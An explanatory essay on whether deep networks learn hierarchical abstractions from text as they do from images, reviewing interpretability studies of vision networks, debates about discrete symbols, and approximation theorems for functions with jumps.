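# Whether deep networks learn hierarchical abstractions from streams of symbols as they do from images

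## What is the question, and why might symbols be harder than pixels?

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. Engineers build a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings start out random. They run many examples through it and adjust the settings until the outputs are right. The steps are arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. In the 2010s deep networks became the main method for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers who examined the trained networks found detectors that no engineer had designed, for edges in the early layers, then for arrangements of edges, then for parts of objects, and then for whole objects.

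A photograph reaches a computer as a grid of light measurements, while a sentence reaches it as a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and nothing in the computer's code for "c" makes it more like "k" than like "w". It is no longer in dispute that deep networks can produce good text. But since well before current language models existed, people have argued about whether networks learn from text in stages, as they do from images, building from letters to words to phrases to meanings, and about how much data they need.

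### How a network learns

A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes another list, h = f(Wx + b). W is a table of adjustable numbers called weights, b is a list of adjustable constants, and f is a simple function applied to each entry, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because two multiplications in a row can be combined into one. The list h becomes the input of the next layer.

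The pattern of activity h is the layer's representation of the current input. A feature is a property of the input that one unit of the layer, or one direction in its activity, responds to. Features form a hierarchy of abstractions when each stage combines features from the stages below and ignores differences that do not matter. Ignoring those differences is as important as combining features. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, can differ in almost every pixel if the dog has moved, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can look nearly identical pixel by pixel. A useful dog detector has to treat the two photographs of the Samoyed alike and still distinguish the Samoyed from the wolf.

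Networks are trained by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. Backpropagation calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and the training program then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. The loss must change smoothly as the weights change, but the input does not need to be smooth, and much confusion about text comes from mixing up these two kinds of smoothness.

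Network types differ in how they connect their layers. Convolutional networks, which produced most of the early image results, connect each unit to only a small patch of the layer below. They use the same weights at every position, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the picture. Pooling steps between layers keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the next layer insensitive to small shifts.

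A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state forward. In the simplest version, the state after symbol x_t is h_t = f(Wh_{t−1} + Ux_t), with the same weight matrices W and U at every step. The best-known type, the LSTM, adds memory cells that can hold a value over many steps. Unrolled over a hundred letters, a recurrent network is a hundred layers deep, but *Training and analysing deep recurrent neural networks* (2013) argues that this depth mainly provides memory, not processing in stages, because new input arrives at every step. To get stages, designers stack several recurrent layers, each reading the states of the one beneath. A transformer, the network type behind current language models, carries no hidden state forward. At each position it computes a weighted average of the representations of all earlier positions, with weights that depend on their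 content.

All of these can learn from raw, unlabeled text by predicting the next symbol. The network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next.

Symbols must be converted to numbers before a network can process them, usually by one-hot coding. With 26 letters, each letter becomes a list of 26 entries, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The distance between any two different letters is then √(1² + 1²) = √2, so "a" is as far from "b" as from "z". Numbering the letters 1 to 26 would be shorter, but it would place "a" close to "b" when they are not close in any sense that matters for reading.

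One-hot coding also lets gradient descent work with letters. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2021) point out in *Discrete and continuous representations and processing in deep learning* that functions on discrete sets have no gradient, so backpropagation cannot pass through them. But multiplying W by a one-hot list picks out one column of W, a list of ordinary numbers that training can adjust. This column is the letter's learned vector, or embedding. Although the letters themselves are discrete, training can move the vector for "c" a little way towards the vector for "k", and it tends to do so if the two letters are used in similar ways in the training text.

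### Three things called discontinuity

People who call text "discontinuous" or "discrete" can mean at least three things, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about images and text.

A jump is a sharp change between neighbouring values in the input. In an image, the brightness might run 231, 230, 232 along a white wall and then drop to 18 where a black cat's ear begins. Images are mostly smooth, and their jumps are informative because they are rare. In text, neighbouring letters are nearly always different, and no difference between letters is slight, so jumps occur almost everywhere and their positions carry very little information.

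A jump in the answer is a case in which a tiny change of the input changes the correct output. Change one letter and "cat" becomes "cut". Images have such cases too: a few dark pixels that close the gap in a handwritten "C" turn it into an "O". They are less common, though. *Semantic Stealth* (2024), a study of attacks on text classifiers, describes the asymmetry from the attacker's side. An attacker can adjust each pixel smoothly and leave the picture looking the same to a person, whereas a small edit to a text may alter its meaning or break its grammar. (When such an attack on an image succeeds, the network's output jumps and the correct answer stays put, which is a fault in the network and no property of images.)

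The remaining sense concerns the alphabet itself, which may have no measure of nearness. Brightness 100 is close to brightness 101, but letters have no such order, and neither do words taken as bare symbols. Some images also lack nearness, though ordinary photographs never do. In a land-use map that stores forest as colour 3, water as colour 4 and housing as colour 5, the numbers are only names. New Savanna's *How is a text like an image?* (2022), a blog post, extends this idea with a thought experiment in which every word in the language gets its own arbitrary colour and each text becomes a string of coloured beads. A model trained on the beads would learn exactly what a model trained on the words learns, but a person looking at the strings would see a meaningless jumble.

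Computers store both pixels and tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model takes as its units) as discrete values, but only tokens are discrete to begin with. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) uses this difference to explain why a result it proves for token inputs does not carry over to images. Light varies continuously, and pixel values come in steps only because the camera rounds them. There is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) attributes the relative ease of scaling up image generators partly to the fact that quantities like light intensity are inherently continuous.

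### The case for a difference

The lack of nearness between symbols also matters mathematically, because the best-known theorems that neural networks can approximate "any" function apply to continuous functions. In *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning*, Zadrozny (2022) asked what happens to that guarantee when the input and output are both strings of digits. His example was the "look and say" puzzle, in which each string describes the one before. For example, 1211 is "one 1, one 2, two 1s", so the next string is 111221. Under this rule, a small change in the input often causes a large change in the output. If the middle digit of 111 becomes a 2, the correct output changes from 31 to 111211.

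Infinitely many continuous functions agree with the rule on every digit string, and Zadrozny's worry is that nothing in the data singles out one of them as the natural way to fill the gaps. He trained an LSTM and several attention-based networks on two million examples. One of the attention-based networks made only 33 errors on 10,000 test strings, yet the networks made mistakes on the opening terms of the puzzle itself. But the training strings came from 15-digit strings with long runs cut to three digits, so they could not include inputs as short as "1" or "11", and the later terms of the puzzle are longer than anything in training. The small networks of 2022 therefore failed to extend a rule to new lengths, but the lack of a natural continuous extension may not have been the reason.

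*The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the blog of the deep learning library Keras, makes the point more broadly, arguing that a deep network can only bend and stretch its data smoothly and that most programs one might want to learn are not transformations of that kind. In a 2015 tutorial, Karpathy had described recurrent networks in nearly opposite terms, writing that training an ordinary network is optimisation over functions, while training a recurrent one is "optimization over programs". Which description fits better is partly an empirical question that neither text settles.

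Brendan O'Connor also argues that text and images differ, but on his account text is in one respect easier. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a very large network on unlabelled video stills and found that one of its units responded to cats. *The $60,000 cat* (O'Connor, 2012) compares that detector with one for the concept "cat" in text. The image network took 1,152,000 CPU-hours, or $61,056 at the cloud prices of the day. The text detector was one line of code that splits a text wherever a non-letter occurs and looks for the word "cat", and it took 147 millionths of a second to prepare.

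O'Connor argued that words are already a massive reduction of human experience, since three letters cover cats of every shape and colour. People also shaped words for communication, which isn't true of the light that falls on a retina. A program that starts from words therefore starts with much of the abstraction that an image network has to learn. He thought a fairer comparison would be a system that has to discover words without supervision, such as a word segmenter that works out where the words are in unbroken text. Written English already marks those boundaries with spaces.

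A word carries far less information than an image, even when its one-hot code is a longer list of numbers. A reader commenting on the post argued that using words does not reduce dimensionality, because the images in question had about 120,000 dimensions (200 × 200 pixels in three colours) and English has more words than that. The count is right, but only one place in a one-hot list can be filled, so a list with 120,000 places carries at most log₂ 120,000, or about 17 bits. The image, at eight bits per value, takes up to 960,000 bits. The reader also objected that the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, which is harder to dismiss. O'Connor's one-liner finds "cat" but does nothing with "the cat that the dog chased", and he acknowledged this limit when he suggested that the next step for text was to "go compositional".

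Three years later, Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, took up the question in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). He was answering, among others, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who doubted that deep learning would solve language. Jordan found the results less impressive than those in vision, and he was less convinced that huge amounts of data plus a black-box network was the right approach. Manning agreed about the results, since error rates had fallen by 25% or 50% in a single step in speech and object recognition but not in higher-level language tasks. He was much less persuaded by Jordan's doubt about the method.

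Manning wrote that the gains in language so far had come less from a hierarchy of increasingly abstract representations than from word vectors, which are learned lists of numbers that place similar words near one another. These vectors supply the similarity that symbols themselves lack, and this takes only a single layer. He still expected depth to prove useful and pointed to early results in machine translation.

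An experiment from that period fits his diagnosis. *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) compared shallow, wide convolutional networks with deep ones, including a 29-layer network that read single characters, and found no significant advantage for depth. The paper suggests that the discrete, sparse coding of text may be one reason. An explanation at least as plausible is that sorting reviews or news stories by topic often takes little more than noticing which words occur, and a network gains nothing from learning a hierarchy the task doesn't need. Jordan's doubt about results no longer holds, given what transformers trained on huge amounts of text can now do. His doubt about method was also wrong, at least as a forecast. But strong results from deep networks don't show what the depth contributes.

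### The case for sameness, and the argument from images

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave the classic statement of the opposite view in a 2015 review. They argued that deep networks work because they exploit the fact that many natural signals are compositional hierarchies, in which higher-level features are combinations of lower-level ones. In images, edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. Similarly, sounds form phones and phonemes, which form syllables, then words, then sentences. On this view, how a signal is put together matters much more than whether its smallest pieces are smooth.

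But their list for language starts from sound, which is a continuous signal. Written text starts a few levels higher, at letters, where nearness is already lost. So the claim covers text only if missing or arbitrary lower levels don't make the higher ones harder to learn.

There is some reason to think that deep networks can learn hierarchical abstractions from symbols. Cartuyvels and colleagues observe that language networks turn tokens into vectors at the start and, if at all, back into tokens at the end. Virtually all the computation in between is on continuous numbers, as in vision, so from the second layer up, text and image networks receive similar input. An early practical example is *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which the same LSTM method, predicting one data point at a time, handled both Wikipedia text and online handwriting, which consists of real-valued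 data. On the text, it reached 1.67 bits per character on validation data with its weights held fixed, compared with about 4.75 for uniform guessing among 26 letters and a space. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that the old choice between the two approaches was a false one because the architectures allow both continuous and symbol-like representations.

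The argument from images tries to get to the same conclusion more directly. Written out, it runs:

1. Images contain discontinuities: pixel values jump at the edges of objects.
2. Deep networks trained on images learn a hierarchy of abstractions all the same.
3. So discontinuity in the data does not prevent deep networks from learning such a hierarchy.
4. Text has a hierarchical structure too, and what sets it apart from images is that it is discontinuous.
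5. So deep networks can learn a hierarchy of abstractions from text.

The argument from images is enough to answer a crude objection. In 2017 Riza Berkan published an article contending that deep learning could not easily handle language, because language does not come from a continuous function. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Can be Applied to Natural Language Processing* (2017) replied mainly that the methods worked, with or without a theory, and a reply in a forum thread, *Can deep learning work well for natural languages?*, also pointed to the results. The argument from images would have given them a principled answer as well, because photographs are not smooth data and networks still learn from them.

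A more careful opponent could object that the argument relies on three different senses of "discontinuity". Images have jumps in the input, because pixel values change abruptly at edges. Text also has frequent jumps in the answer and an alphabet without nearness, and edges are no evidence that networks can handle either of those. Repairing the argument would take evidence from symbols, not photographs, that learned vectors make up for the missing nearness and that networks can learn rules in which one symbol changes everything. Even then, the argument would show only that learning a hierarchy from text is possible, and it might still take far more examples than images do. When a learner uses nothing about the task's structure, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. With 27 symbols, there are about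 200 trillion different strings of ten.

### What would count as an answer

Evidence of a hierarchy would be features at several levels, say for vowels, the ends of words and noun phrases, with the higher ones built from the lower. Fluent output is not enough, because a network could produce plausible words from stored letter sequences without any feature that corresponds to a word.

The network also has to find the levels itself. Spaces between words, a fixed vocabulary of tokens and grammatical labels each supply a level in advance, as the spaces did for O'Connor's one-liner. A network that starts from words may still learn grammar, but that doesn't show that networks can find words.

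The network also has to apply the features it has learned to new cases. Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's representations to test what information they hold. A probe can detect plural nouns in a layer even when nothing later in the network uses that information. A better test uses a word absent from the network's training data. Suppose that after "the blicks near the house" the network gives "are" a higher probability than "is". It cannot have memorized that phrase, and the noun next to the verb is singular, so the prediction has to come from something it has learned about plural subjects.

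## What hierarchy do deep networks learn from images?

The argument from images depends on the claim that networks trained on photographs learn a hierarchy of abstractions. That claim should meet the same standard as the claim about text. Much of the best-known evidence consists of pictures of what single units respond to. These pictures can show that the levels exist, but showing that one level draws on another requires examining the weights, which few people tried before 2020.

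### Levels without labels

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) trained a convolutional deep belief network on unlabeled images in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*. A deep belief network learns one layer at a time. Training adjusts the first layer's weights until the layer assigns high probability to images like those in the training set. Those weights are then frozen, and the layer's activity becomes the training data for the next layer.

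After training on photographs of natural scenes, the 24 filters in the first layer, each 10 by 10 pixels, detected edges at various angles. Many of the 100 filters in the second layer responded to contours, corners and the boundaries between surfaces. The team then put two new layers on top of a first layer learned from natural scenes, and trained the new layers on up to 100 unlabelled pictures of a single kind of object, such as faces or cars. The lower new layer learned parts of the object, and the upper one combined those parts into larger pieces.

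Lee's team trained three networks, one each on faces, motorbikes and cars, and tested how well single features in each layer distinguished the network's own category from the other two. They scored each feature by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
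| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The first layer learned oriented edges from photographs only when Lee's team added a rule that kept most units inactive for any given image. Training a network only on faces also gives it some help, because somebody has already sorted the pictures. But the sorting doesn't fully explain the effect, since the higher layers still became more selective when the team trained a network on a mixture of four categories.

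In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) went much further in this direction. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines for three days. The network had three stages, each of which filtered small regions, pooled neighbouring responses and normalised the contrast. They trained it to reconstruct its input while keeping the activity of its pooling units low.

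The team then tested every unit as a yes-or-no face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, while answering "no face" to everything would score 64.8%. The famous cat unit scored 74.8% on a test set with the same proportions. That is ten points better than always answering "no", which makes it a rather poor cat detector.

The result is still good evidence of learning because the control experiments were careful. Le's team chose the best unit, and the best of 20 thresholds, on the test images, which inflates the score. But the same search through an untrained network with random weights reached only 66.0% for cats, so luck accounts for little of the gain. The best first-layer unit reached 67.1%, so the later stages added most of the gain. When the team removed every training image in which a standard program found a face, the accuracy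 of the best face unit fell to 72.5%, below that of a simple filter.

Learning from the unlabelled frames accounted for only about a third of the network's improvement in object recognition over the previous best result. After training on the frames and then on labels, the network identified 15.8% of images correctly among 22,000 ImageNet categories, up from 9.3%. The same network trained on the labels alone got 13.6%.

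### From pictures to counts

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied what the units inside a trained network respond to. They picked one unit, set all other activity in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. Pooling discards the position of each strongest response, so they recorded those positions on the forward pass and restored them on the reverse pass. The result is an image of the pattern that excited the unit.

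The method depends on that record. When *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) applied it to a network without pooling layers, it produced no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers, which suggests that some of the structure in such images comes from the recorded positions. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) raises the broader problem that the researchers who make visualisations usually also interpret them.

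Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a count. They gathered images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, among them colours, textures, materials, parts and objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they highlighted the places where its activity was in its top 0.5%, and then compared this area M with the area L that people had marked for a concept:

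IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the overlap divided by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but the team found that other thresholds changed the detector counts without changing how networks ranked.

In AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, the first two layers mostly detected colours and textures, and the fifth had more detectors for parts and objects. Training the network to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts produced more of these high-level detectors than training it to recognise objects. The place network was given no object labels, so it must have learned to detect objects without them.

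The method can only find concepts on its list, which has few low-level concepts. Among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted the method's labels for 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. Labels can also be misleading. For example, one unit in an early layer of another network, InceptionV1, correlates best with cats, but on closer inspection it seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

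Bau's team also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A layer can therefore hold all the information needed to recognise a lamp without having a lamp unit, but training had still aligned many concepts with single units.

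### One chain, from edges to a car

None of this shows how a higher feature comes out of lower ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the answer in the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. The circuit for curves starts at the pixels:

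1. Most units in the first layer detect either an edge at one angle or a contrast between two colours.
2. Units in the second layer add up edge detectors with similar angles, including pairs with light and dark swapped. They respond to an edge whichever side is darker.
3. The third layer joins short pieces of edge into lines and very small curves.
4. Early curve detectors appear in the fourth layer.
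5. The fifth layer has a family of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a curve at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

Take the step from the fourth layer to the fifth. The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a grid of 5 by 5 weights, one for each relative position. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. So the later unit responds when small curves line up along a larger one, and evidence for a curve bending the other way suppresses it. (The 25 numbers are a simplification. InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps, and multiplying them together ignores a point between them where negative values become zero.)

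Networks then combine curves into larger shapes. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that one pattern of weights combines small curves into a small circle detector in the fourth layer, and the same pattern combines the fifth layer's large curves into a large circle detector in the sixth.

Two layers above that is a unit that detects cars. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its region and wheels in the lower part. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Visualizing Weights* by generating an image, for each position in the unit's weights, of what the weights there collectively respond to. The car unit's weights don't show whether the wheel units draw on the circle units, though that is a natural guess.

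InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads shows how a network can learn to ignore an irrelevant difference, in this case which way the head faces. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later unit then adds the two together and responds to heads facing either way. Olah's team were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found this solution, because it would have been simpler to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

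In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether units they called curve detectors do detect curves. They drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. The best curves drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activity, and colour and brightness made little difference. One of the team also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of one unit's total activity, by a measure the team considers conservative. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), members of the same group tested their explanation more directly by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1. Its units behaved approximately like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

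Changes in an artificial curve's orientation or curvature that were too small for a person to notice could move a unit's activity by several standard deviations. The units do detect curves, but their responses are fragile, and this fragility starts as early as the second layer.

This account is also incomplete. Each unit has a long tail of small weights, and Voss's team do not know how much they contribute to the computation. Some units respond to unrelated things. For example, one fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The car detector is a single unit, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah's team call this superposition. It probably saves units, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

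Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same network with a tool from the study of language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activity, and only a few of the strengths fᵢ(x) are above zero for any one input. In the layer with the curve detectors, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as there were units in the branch she studied. Some of the new directions detect curves at orientations for which the network has no dedicated unit. A puzzling unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two ordinary curve features, plus a remnant of the double one that shrank as Gorton made the decomposition sparser. These are selected examples, as Gorton acknowledges, and they fit with Bau's rotation test. Units are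 better places to look for features than random directions are, but some features lie between units.

### Texture and patches

A network can contain shape detectors and still label images mainly by texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes two studies from the University of Tübingen that suggest this. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the silhouette of a cat filled with elephant skin. People who looked at hundreds of these images named the shape almost every time, while four standard classification networks tended to label the images by texture, so the cat was classified as an elephant.

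The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who was not involved in the work, explained why this reliance on texture is not so odd. Far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than lie on its outline, and the first steps of a network detect local detail. Cats in ordinary photographs also have cat fur, so training on such photographs rarely penalises a network for relying on the fur.

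Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge took the opposite approach to the question, using a type of network called a BagNet. It cuts a photograph into tiny patches, scores each patch separately for evidence of a bicycle, a bird and so on, and adds up the scores. It does not use the patches' relative positions, yet it recognised objects with surprising accuracy.

The BagNet result resembles the finding that shallow networks match deep ones at sorting documents. It undermines the common inference that a network that classifies ImageNet well must have assembled objects from parts. But it doesn't show what other networks do. The weights of InceptionV1 encode windows above wheels, a spatial arrangement that a BagNet could not use at the scale of a whole car.

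The texture result is more serious because it concerns standard networks. Geirhos's team partly addressed it by repainting the training photographs in various artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and retraining the same networks. The networks then relied much more on shape, as people do, and became better at classifying noisy images, even though they had not been trained on that kind of noise. The architecture can therefore learn to use global shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does too little to encourage this.

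Olah's team reply that many people go too far in concluding from studies like these that networks represent only texture. The curve detectors respond to curves regardless of texture, and the dog-head circuit represents which way a head faces. Both sides can be right, because the staged features exist in the weights but the final label may depend on them less than the textbook account suggests.

### How much of the order comes from the wiring?

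Some of the progression from edges to objects follows from how these networks connect their units. A first-layer filter covers 10 by 10 pixels in Lee's network and 18 by 18 in Le's. Neither could detect a whole face that fills a 200-pixel picture, whatever the training data. Units in higher layers cover larger areas, so large features can only appear there.

The wiring doesn't explain everything, though. Le's untrained network had the same connections as the trained one but could hardly detect cats. Even when every unit in the first layer connects to every pixel, the layer learns small edge filters, with copies at different positions, angles and sizes, as Olah and colleagues note in their article on equivariance. So images themselves lead a network to learn local edges, at least at the first level.

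The evidence for the higher levels is narrower. Olah's team found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal, and all four networks are convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them from the first layer on, so its architecture doesn't restrict large features to the higher layers. The circuits in InceptionV1 therefore can't show whether a vision transformer builds objects in the same order. Transformers trained on text can also combine distant inputs from the first layer, so if they learn in stages, the order has to come from the text and the training.

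## Why do sharp edges in images not stop them?

An edge in a photograph is a jump between neighbouring pixels, but a network that labels photographs takes in the whole grid of pixels at once. Mathematically, a grey photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is a single point in a space with 40,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. The edges help to determine where that point lies, and a picture of fog, which has no edges, is a different point in the same space.

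Learning depends on how the correct answer changes as the point representing an image moves. If every pixel of a cat's black ear becomes one step brighter, the point moves a little and the picture still shows a cat. A photograph can therefore be full of sharp edges while the answer around it stays constant. Jumps in the answer are a greater problem. They occur at the borders in the space of images where the answer changes from "cat" to "no cat", and mathematicians can explain fairly precisely why networks cope with them.

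### Near inputs, near answers

Suppose a learner has n examples, each an input x with a measured answer y = f(x) + noise, and has to estimate the function f. If f could be anything at all, the examples would reveal nothing about any other input. The usual remedy is the smoothness assumption, that near inputs have near answers. In its simplest form, for some constant L,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

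The learner can then copy the nearest example's answer, and its error, apart from the noise, is at most L times the distance to that example.

It is hard to have an example near every input. If the input is one number between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced examples put every input within 0.05 of an example. With two such numbers, keeping both within 0.05 takes 10 × 10 = 100 examples, and with ten numbers it takes ten billion. This is the curse of dimensionality, and photographs have far more than ten dimensions. Stéphane Mallat notes in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) that inputs often have more than a million dimensions, while the number of training examples tends to grow only in proportion to the dimension. As a result, hardly any two examples are close to each other.

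Assuming more smoothness helps, but not enough. If f is β times differentiable and has D inputs, the best squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks like

n^(−2β/(2β+D))

With β = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples when D = 2 and about 67 million (2²⁶) times as many when D = 100.

This formula doesn't explain why deep networks succeed. *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (Imaizumi and Fukumizu, 2018) points out that when f is smooth, many older methods reach the same rate, among them kernel methods, which predict by taking a weighted average of known answers. Imaizumi and Fukumizu therefore looked for an advantage in functions that are smooth in pieces and jump at the borders between them.

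### Building a jump from two units

The most common network unit computes relu(z) = max(z, 0), which has a corner but no jump, and no combination of such units can jump either. Two of them can come close. Take

s(x) = relu(kx + 1/2) − relu(kx − 1/2)

and let k = 10. At x = −0.1 both terms are zero, so s = 0. At x = 0 the first term is 1/2 and the second is zero, so s = 1/2. At x = 0.1 the terms are 1.5 and 0.5, so s = 1, and it stays at 1 from there on. The result is a ramp of width 1/k that imitates a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

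The imitation is wrong only on the ramp. The two halves of the ramp contribute equally, so the total squared error is

2 ∫₀^{1/(2k)} (1/2 − kx)² dx = 1/(12k)

The mean squared error is 1/120 for a ramp of slope k = 10 and 1/12,000 for k = 1,000. A sharper step needs larger weights but no more units. The largest error stays at 1/2 however steep the ramp is, because a continuous function has to pass through 1/2 as it rises from 0 to 1. The theorems therefore use the error averaged over all inputs, which a very narrow ramp barely affects.

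Steps can cut a plane into regions. Replacing x with a weighted sum such as 1 − x₁ − x₂ puts the step along a line. For the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), a network needs three steps, which switch on where x₁ > 0, where x₂ > 0 and where x₁ + x₂ < 1. Their sum is 3 inside the triangle and at most 2 outside it, so one more step, placed at 2.5, gives 1 inside and 0 outside. This takes six units in one layer and two in the next.

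A deep network can represent a curved border by computing a smooth function that changes sign there and then applying a step that turns the sign into 0 or 1. For a disc of radius r, the early layers compute r² − x₁² − x₂². The smooth function is the hard part to approximate, and the jump adds almost no difficulty. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, give this decomposition as the intuitive reason deep networks succeed. They also prove that it works with smooth units such as the sigmoid.

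Squares also have to come from straight pieces. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, use a construction by Dmitry Yarotsky that starts from a tent-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding g into itself doubles the number of tents each time. On that interval,

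x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …

and after m such terms the error is at most 1/4^(m+1). Depth pays off here, since every extra layer doubles the number of bends for the price of a few units. Once a network can square, it can also multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. It can then multiply a smooth function by the 0-or-1 output of a region, which switches the function on inside the region only.

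### How many weights, and how many examples

Adding up such pieces gives any function that is smooth inside a finite number of regions and jumps at their borders. Petersen and Voigtlaender worked out how large a network has to be to approximate one. If the input has d coordinates and the borders are β times differentiable, a network can reach an average error of ε with about

c · ε^(−2(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights, where c does not depend on ε, provided that the function is also smooth enough inside the regions. The exponent contains d − 1 because a border has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, as a curve does in a plane. With d = 2 and β = 2, halving the error takes twice as many weights. With d = 10 it takes 512 times as many.

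Petersen and Voigtlaender also proved that no network can do substantially better if each weight has to fit into a modest number of bits. A list of a network's weights describes the function that the network approximates, and there are too many clearly different piecewise smooth functions for shorter lists to describe them all. They also showed that networks of rectified units need a minimum depth, which grows with β/d but not with the accuracy. This requirement seems to come partly from the type of unit, since *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) obtains optimal rates at constant depth with smooth units.

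A network that is large enough still has to learn from examples. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (in the 2020 paper) let β be the smoothness inside the regions and α the smoothness of the borders. They assumed that the inputs are spread over the whole D-dimensional cube, and proved that the network that best fits n noisy examples has a squared error of about

max{ n^(−2β/(2β+D)), n^(−α/(α+D−1)) }

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the smooth parts, and it is the same as if there were no jumps. The second is the cost of finding the borders. They also proved that no method of any kind can guarantee a better rate.

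The comparison with older methods concerns what statisticians call linear estimators, which predict

f̂(x) = Σᵢ Υᵢ(x; X₁, …, Xₙ) · Yᵢ

Methods such as kernel ridge regression, splines and Gaussian processes give each known answer Yᵢ a weight Υᵢ that depends on the positions of the inputs but not on the answers. Near a border, they average answers from both sides, because the weights are set without the answers that would show where the border is. Their squared error cannot shrink faster than n^(−α/(2α+D−1)).

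When the input has D = 5 dimensions, the function has smoothness β = 2 within each region, and the borders between regions have smoothness α = 4, the network's error shrinks like n^(−4/9) as the number of examples n grows. This is the same rate as without any jumps. A linear estimator can do no better than n^(−1/3). To cut the error to a tenth, the network needs about 180 times as many examples, and the linear estimator needs at least 1,000 times as many. The proven advantage shrinks as the borders become smoother, and in this example it disappears once α reaches 16.

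A small experiment in Imaizumi and Fukumizu's 2018 paper fits the theory. They cut a square in two along a slanted line, put a different smooth function on each side, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is larger than the jump at any point on the line. A network with three hidden layers of three units each had a lower error than two kernel methods and a Fourier-type method at every sample size from 100 to 1,500. The test suits the network because rectified units represent straight borders most easily. They also ran the training from 100 random starting points to reduce the risk of a bad fit.

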